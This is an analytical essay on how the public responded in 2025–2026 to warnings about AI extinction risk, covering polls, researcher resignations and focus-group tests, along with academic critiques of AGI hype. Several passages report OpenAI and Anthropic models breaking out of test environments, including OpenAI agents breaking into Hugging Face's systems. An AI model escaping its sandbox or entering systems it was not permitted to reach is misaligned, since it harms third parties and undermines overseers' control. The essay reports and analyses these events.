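That year YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. The statement may have caused the rise, but so may ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried for the first time. In YouGov's American polls, concern about extinction was slightly lower that November than in April, before the statement appeared. Any effect the statement had on American opinion was therefore small or short-lived.

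A third statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, appeared in October 2025 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, so most people would trust at least one of them.

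In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories were still building the technology, and they asked for a way to slow it down together that no company could create alone.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic. In posts quoted in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

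Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), responded publicly to Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hopkins (2026) writes in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Hubinger meant a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

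Fortune reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hopkins gives a similar number, 104 million, but for views rather than people. The same person can view a post several times, and many users scroll past without reading, so probably far fewer people took in the warning.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown later in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposals for legislation, set out in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. That wait would slow an intelligence explosion considerably, since later doublings take only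 a few weeks in the fast example by Chan and colleagues. It would make little difference to a payroll clerk whose employer is already replacing staff with existing models.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three denied this and said OpenAI was putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Unlike Coxon, these three did not choose to leave, but people who read only headlines may take a dismissal and a resignation as the same warning.

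### Whether it matters who gives the warning

Hubinger's estimate was less new than the reaction to it suggests. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 41% of those asked about the next hundred years gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Hubinger's timeline of "within a decade" was more alarming, but many experts had already published similar figures and drawn far less reaction. The new development in September was that someone had quit his job over the risk and a senior colleague who stayed had agreed with him.

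It is reasonable to take a warning more seriously when it comes from someone who has resigned from an AI company. A chief executive who talks about extinction while raising money for the next model may be sincere, but listeners can also suspect a sales pitch. Someone who resigns has less to gain from making the company's products sound powerful. Coxon told readers that his posts were not a "marketing stunt", and giving up a salary shows that he is sincere, but his forecast might still be wrong.

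His case cannot show whether the source of the warning mattered more than the date, because the posts combined an insider's testimony with a deadline and came with a resignation and Hubinger's support. An experiment could separate the two by giving people the same paragraph with different names and years. Menon and Zhang changed only the year. Meijuan Zhang (2026) has published data from an experiment that changed the source, *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. They then reported their fear of AI and how credible they found the information. Each source had only about 106 readers, so moderate differences between sources would be hard to distinguish from chance.

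The most suggestive evidence on messengers comes from focus groups. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a speech to show their reaction from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In late July, the groups heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

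For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives took future dangers more seriously, and people who had dismissed those dangers as fearmongering no longer did. Participants began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, partly because the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

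That admission is one of several changes between the rounds. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and argued instead that it is dehumanising, which participants liked better. The groups were small, and the firm was looking for effective arguments for regulation. Still, an account of something that had happened seems to have persuaded participants whom three famous figures had not persuaded. This makes sense, because a listener who distrusts Altman can check whether a break-in took place but can't check his opinion about 2030.

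Participants in the first round supported all six regulations that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone can want companies to report dangerous incidents simply because they distrust large companies. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that a warning has made people worry.

Agreement with a famous forecaster is also weak evidence that forecasts make people worry. In May 2026, King's College London found that 56% of the British public agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Almost the same share, 57%, thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment. People may have agreed with Amodei because he said what they already believed.

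Warnings reach more people when they come from a well-known messenger. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. View counts don't show how many viewers changed their minds, however.

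### What the polls around September can show

If Coxon's resignation frightened the country, polls from before and after it should differ. In the clearest comparison, Quinnipiac University asked people in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March.

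This counts against the idea that Americans turned against AI in general. It is weak evidence about the fear Coxon was trying to raise, because his warning was not about daily life. A woman who reads that superintelligence might kill her may still find a chatbot useful for planning meals, and so answer Quinnipiac's question as she did before. Quinnipiac's question about human survival fits the warning much better, but the release includes no March figure for it.

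Other polls suggest that some fears did grow. After its poll of 18 to 21 September, YouGov reported that concerns were "rising quickly". But worry about extinction had been growing since 2025, well before Coxon resigned. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell in 2025 as worry about extinction grew, so the two fears do not always rise together.

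Between late 2024 and spring 2026, the share of Americans concerned about extinction rose by about half a percentage point a month. At that pace, the share would be about three points higher in a September poll than in a March poll even if no insider had resigned. A typical poll of a thousand adults has a margin of error of about three points, so one could hardly separate the effect of one event from the trend by comparing two polls six months apart.

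Even a powerful warning may barely change a national average, because many people never hear it. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. If a warning raised concern by the same amount among people who heard it, and a third of adults heard it, the national average would rise by about two points. The Hugging Face break-in was one of the most important AI stories of the summer, yet most people in Engagious' August groups had not heard of it.

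YouGov reported in September that concern about extinction has risen sharply among liberals since 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives. This matches the July focus groups, in which executives' warnings convinced only liberals. But over those three years, liberals also saw President Trump side with the companies that opposed restrictions. Many of them may have grown more worried about who was in charge of AI than about anything insiders said.

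A better test would use a survey that was already under way when Coxon posted. Researchers could compare answers from the days just before 8 September with answers from just after, so the longer trend would hardly matter. The survey would need to include the same question about survival and a check on who had seen the news. Even this would measure only the first reaction. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all spoken by the time Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September, so polling that late couldn't separate their effects.

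### Workers who see it for themselves

People can also become worried by watching AI do part of their job, without hearing from any expert. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). On average, workers gave a 20% chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't.

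These numbers are very high. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% a year, or about 24% over two years, so AI alone would account for most of that risk. Yet Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to it. The workers mostly feared something they expected, since it had not happened to them or to many people like them.

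Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what to expect from AI by using it. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who used AI for ten more hours a week rated the risk 3.2 points higher. People with above-average fear were also more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while less fearful people were more likely to use it for writing. A programmer who watches a model write working code sees it do the central part of her job, unlike a manager who uses it to tidy up emails.

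A forecast may mean more to that programmer than to someone who has never used AI, which could help explain why a paragraph about 2026 had so little effect on a cross-section of Americans in 2024. But experience at work can explain only part of the fear. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which at the estimated rate adds less than two points, and workers who never use it in their jobs still gave an average of 18%. Since 53% of those workers put the risk below 5%, a minority must have given very high numbers. Some of that minority may use chatbots at home or know someone who has lost work. The rest must have got the idea from other people, and it could easily have started with forecasts.

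## The case that the expectation is exaggerated

Some critics of the AGI forecast argue that people believe in AGI largely because companies and investors profit from the belief. Others accept that AI will become very capable, but expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout.

### How a promise gains credibility

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a future technology change what people do today. In his 1993 dissertation *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into an obligation. Engineers say something will soon be possible, managers and funders include it in their plans, and the engineers then have to deliver it. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and he later revised this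 to every two years. Chip companies planned around the doubling because they expected their rivals to do the same, and their investment helped the prediction come true.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises a similar account from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), in which a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as especially important when there is no product to sell yet, because investors have to keep paying before anyone knows whether the technology is useful.

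Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. The money pays for the chips and researchers needed to produce a better model, which makes the next promise about AGI easier to believe.

None of this implies that the promise is false. Moore's prediction held for decades, partly because people believed it. Other promises fail even when many people believe them, and Nik Brown describes biotechnology as going through "cycles of hype and disappointment". The huge sums going into AGI are weak evidence that it will arrive, since each investor is partly reacting to the others, but the investment itself makes AGI somewhat more likely.

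### A promise with no due date

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the promise of AGI is unusually durable. Ordinary hype collapses when the product disappoints, as when investors leave a company whose promised better insulin doesn't work. In "deep hype", the promise is to transform civilisation at some uncertain time, so nobody can check it now.

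The paper examines statements and documents from leading figures in AGI and finds uncertainty in nine areas. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five are its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. In each area, vagueness makes it easier to make large promises. Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Sam Altman has promised enormous change but also said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". He also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers to solve some of the problems that AI such as OpenAI's may create.

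Belsunces Gonçalves identifies a real weakness in many predictions, but the theory is hard to test. It counts hopes and fears, near and distant dates, and support for and opposition to regulation all as signs of deep hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI leader could say that would count against it. The paper also doesn't explain how it chose its documents, so we cannot tell how typical they are.

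Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. That may be true of some executives, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he repeated the estimate in 2023, after the investment boom had begun.

### Two essays by rival executives

Barkett uses a smaller but clearer selection, with a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about a thousand words and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten thousand. The two men lead competing companies and write very differently, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays:

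- The author plays down any claim to be a prophet, then makes sweeping predictions.
- He presents AGI as the next step in human history, so that decisions by particular companies look inevitable.
- He admits that there are risks, but the admission doesn't change his conclusion.
- He describes a future that seems to need his company, without mentioning its commercial interests.

Amodei worries about sounding like a propagandist, but also predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up years of expensive choices between research methods as "deep learning worked".

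Barkett concludes that companies in this position are drawn to this kind of writing whatever their leaders' personalities. Two essays cannot establish that, and both belong to a genre that encourages optimism. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is mainly about AI's dangers, so he does much more there than concede them in a preface. The paper also doesn't examine whether readers believed either essay. Barkett objects that the two men present choices as settled when people outside their companies should have a say, but doesn't say that they are wrong about AGI.

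### Warnings as advertising

Critics also distrust the companies' warnings because a forecast that AI could end the world implies that it is powerful enough to be useful in business, which may impress investors and customers. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that distract from urgent present problems. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, criticizes the warnings of September 2026 on related grounds, arguing that both the panic over rogue machines and the excitement over AI's benefits rely on misleading metaphors that distort policy.

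The advertising theory does not explain everything about the warnings. Belsunces Gonçalves compares the uncertainty around AGI with the doubts that tobacco companies spread about the dangers of smoking. But tobacco companies said their product might be safe, whereas AI executives say theirs might kill people. If the executives meant to win over the public, they have done badly, since most Americans have little or no trust in them, though investors may react differently. The September alarm was also partly a response to something that had already happened, the break-in at Hugging Face.

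A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. When Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he proposed that the government license the most powerful AI systems. If complying with such a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, but a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule because it keeps competitors out.

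Whether this happens depends on the rule. A law that applied only to the most expensive training runs would not affect the start-up, and the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would mainly affect the leading developers, including his own company. Some people who did not expect AGI soon have also wanted regulation. At the same Senate hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus said "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence", but he still called for safety reviews before companies release AI widely.

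Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If we dismissed people for having a financial interest, we would have to dismiss people on both sides.

### The ideology behind AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of ideas as well as money. They trace it to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism, the oldest, wants to improve human beings through technology. Longtermism, the most recent, gives great moral weight to the people who might live in the far future.

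Gebru and Torres trace the members, funders and goals that these movements share, and connect the movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, people who promise paradise from AGI and people who fear it will cause extinction belong to the same tradition. Both groups treat AGI as the event that will decide humanity's future, and both draw money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as badly paid workers who label its training data.

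The history helps explain why some wealthy people cared about AGI long before most researchers did. But the origin of an idea doesn't tell us whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistical measure of correlation, were leading eugenicists, but correlation is still sound mathematics. The ideology also can't explain most of the expectation today. Few of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people, so most are unlikely to follow these movements.

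Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry, but AGI has no such specification because it is supposed to do anything anywhere. They would rather see developers build systems for defined tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did things outside their exercises that the company had not prevented, which supports this argument.

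Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the criticism to the name of the field, calling it a "marketing term" even in the 1950s grant proposal that introduced it. The name groups together programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and translate languages, as if one machine could do them all. This objection was strong when each task needed its own system, but it is weaker now that the same family of models writes software and proves theorems.

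### Evidence that doesn't come from the companies

AI companies can profit from claims that AGI will be transformative, but people can still check those claims against evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

Mathematical proofs are the best evidence of this kind. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A sceptic can rely on the checking program rather than Anthropic's word. But companies choose which successes to announce, so the proofs don't show how often the models fail or how well they would do in a job where nobody can check the answer.

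Outside testers such as METR and Epoch AI fill some of that gap. They need access to the companies' models, so they are not completely independent, but they do publish unflattering results. Epoch AI, for example, found that two leading models could not match a recent human invention in AI training.

Forecasters without a stake in AI companies also take AGI seriously. Superforecasters thought it as likely this century as the LEAP experts did. But their independence is limited. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes technology as full of formal and informal predictions, and anyone who forecasts AI has read years of news coverage that the companies helped to create. Academics may also gain grants and prestige when their field seems important.

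Some people have made sacrifices for their opinions, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) People who make such sacrifices are probably not trying to sell a product, but Gebru and Torres could reply that a sincere follower of an ideology would act the same way.

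The concern is also older than the AI industry, so the companies did not invent it as a sales technique. Norbert Wiener warned about automation in 1949 and about machines with the wrong goals in 1960. Belsunces Gonçalves credits the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, but Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used it in 1997, in a paper about the danger of an arms race in new technologies. Wiener also expected a crisis within twenty years, which should make us careful about predicted dates.

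### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect its effects to be very large but to take decades. Their argument doesn't depend on questioning anyone's motives.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit, so law firms don't change twice as fast just because models improve twice as fast.

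Electricity shows why the last stage takes so long. Many early factories just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Radiology is a more recent case. According to Prospect, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists.

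In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accuse AI's promoters of confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but few may use it for anything important. In surveys, most American doctors say they use AI, but this includes using it to type up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered slower, more careful "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

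Some barriers can fall quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in two months but took about a year to grow from there to 200 million. Growth then sped up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. An awkward product is evidently a much easier barrier to remove than a hospital's rules on liability.

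Even heavy use of AI may produce little of value. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, the lawyers work faster, but the court may not decide the case any better. In other fields, AI doesn't speed up the slowest part of the work. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from not modernising it is obvious, and a more capable model would not by itself get the replacement approved.

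The two researchers also expect people to stay in control, because what an AI system can do depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and recommend making society resilient to accidents and attacks instead of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they offer these two predictions as tests that could prove them wrong. The forecasting prediction would still hold if AI only matched a team of experts, but a company could then replace the experts with something much cheaper.

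### What its authors and opponents said in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a major AI conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. This gives the exception more weight than the 2025 guide did. The guide said that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the machine, and admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan still maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

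"We're not AI skeptics," he said, and described AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. So by Karnofsky's definition, one of the best-known critics of AGI forecasts expects transformative AI, though he disagrees with the forecasters about how fast it will come and who will be in charge. He made the same general case in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). According to the episode's description, earlier revolutionary technologies give us "a road map".

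His talk also dealt with what anxious workers should do. People who expect AI to replace them may try to get rich before their skills lose their value. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, those who chased money will have wasted what he considers perhaps the best time in history to learn. Workers can also make the opposite mistake, by spending five years and all their savings on learning a skill that AI then takes over, which leaves them without the job or the money.

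The blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If it will, theahura argues, then almost by definition no jobs will be left. To fill gaps in what AI can do, companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and add the recordings to the next model's training data.

This oversimplifies the question. In Restrepo's model, some people still have jobs, at low wages, even though AGI can do everything. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume the same AI abilities, the economists still disagreed widely about employment. But the point about training data weakens the comparison with electricity. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric motors, whereas an AI agent that can learn a clerk's job from recordings could use the clerk's existing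 software and email account.

Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people's motives for believing something about AI aren't evidence of what AI will do. The same objection applies to the claim that people believe in AGI because it is profitable.

### Which criticisms still hold

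Some of the critics' claims about the technology are now out of date. In 2025 Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as almost entirely speculative, with no clear way to make money. AGI still doesn't exist, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have very large revenues from systems they regard as steps towards it. It is still uncertain whether their profits will ever justify the investment. Language models also produced new mathematical results that year, which disproved the belief that they can only repeat what people already know.

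The guide also says the AI community is "nowhere close" to self-improving AI. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in September 2025, because AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research with little supervision. But the models' failure in Epoch AI's test suggests they still lack an important part of a researcher's ability.

The argument about control has weakened more. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Other organizations didn't have to adopt the agents first, so slow diffusion offered no protection. The incident shows that some dangers can arise before adoption begins, though not that control is impossible, since people regained control and the damage was limited.

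The argument about slow adoption has held up much better. AI's effects on GDP and total employment were still small in 2026, even though its abilities grew faster than most forecasters expected. It remains unclear how much AI has raised productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this combination, and said the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025. That forecast still looks reasonable for most office workers, but very few mathematicians would say it fits their own work.
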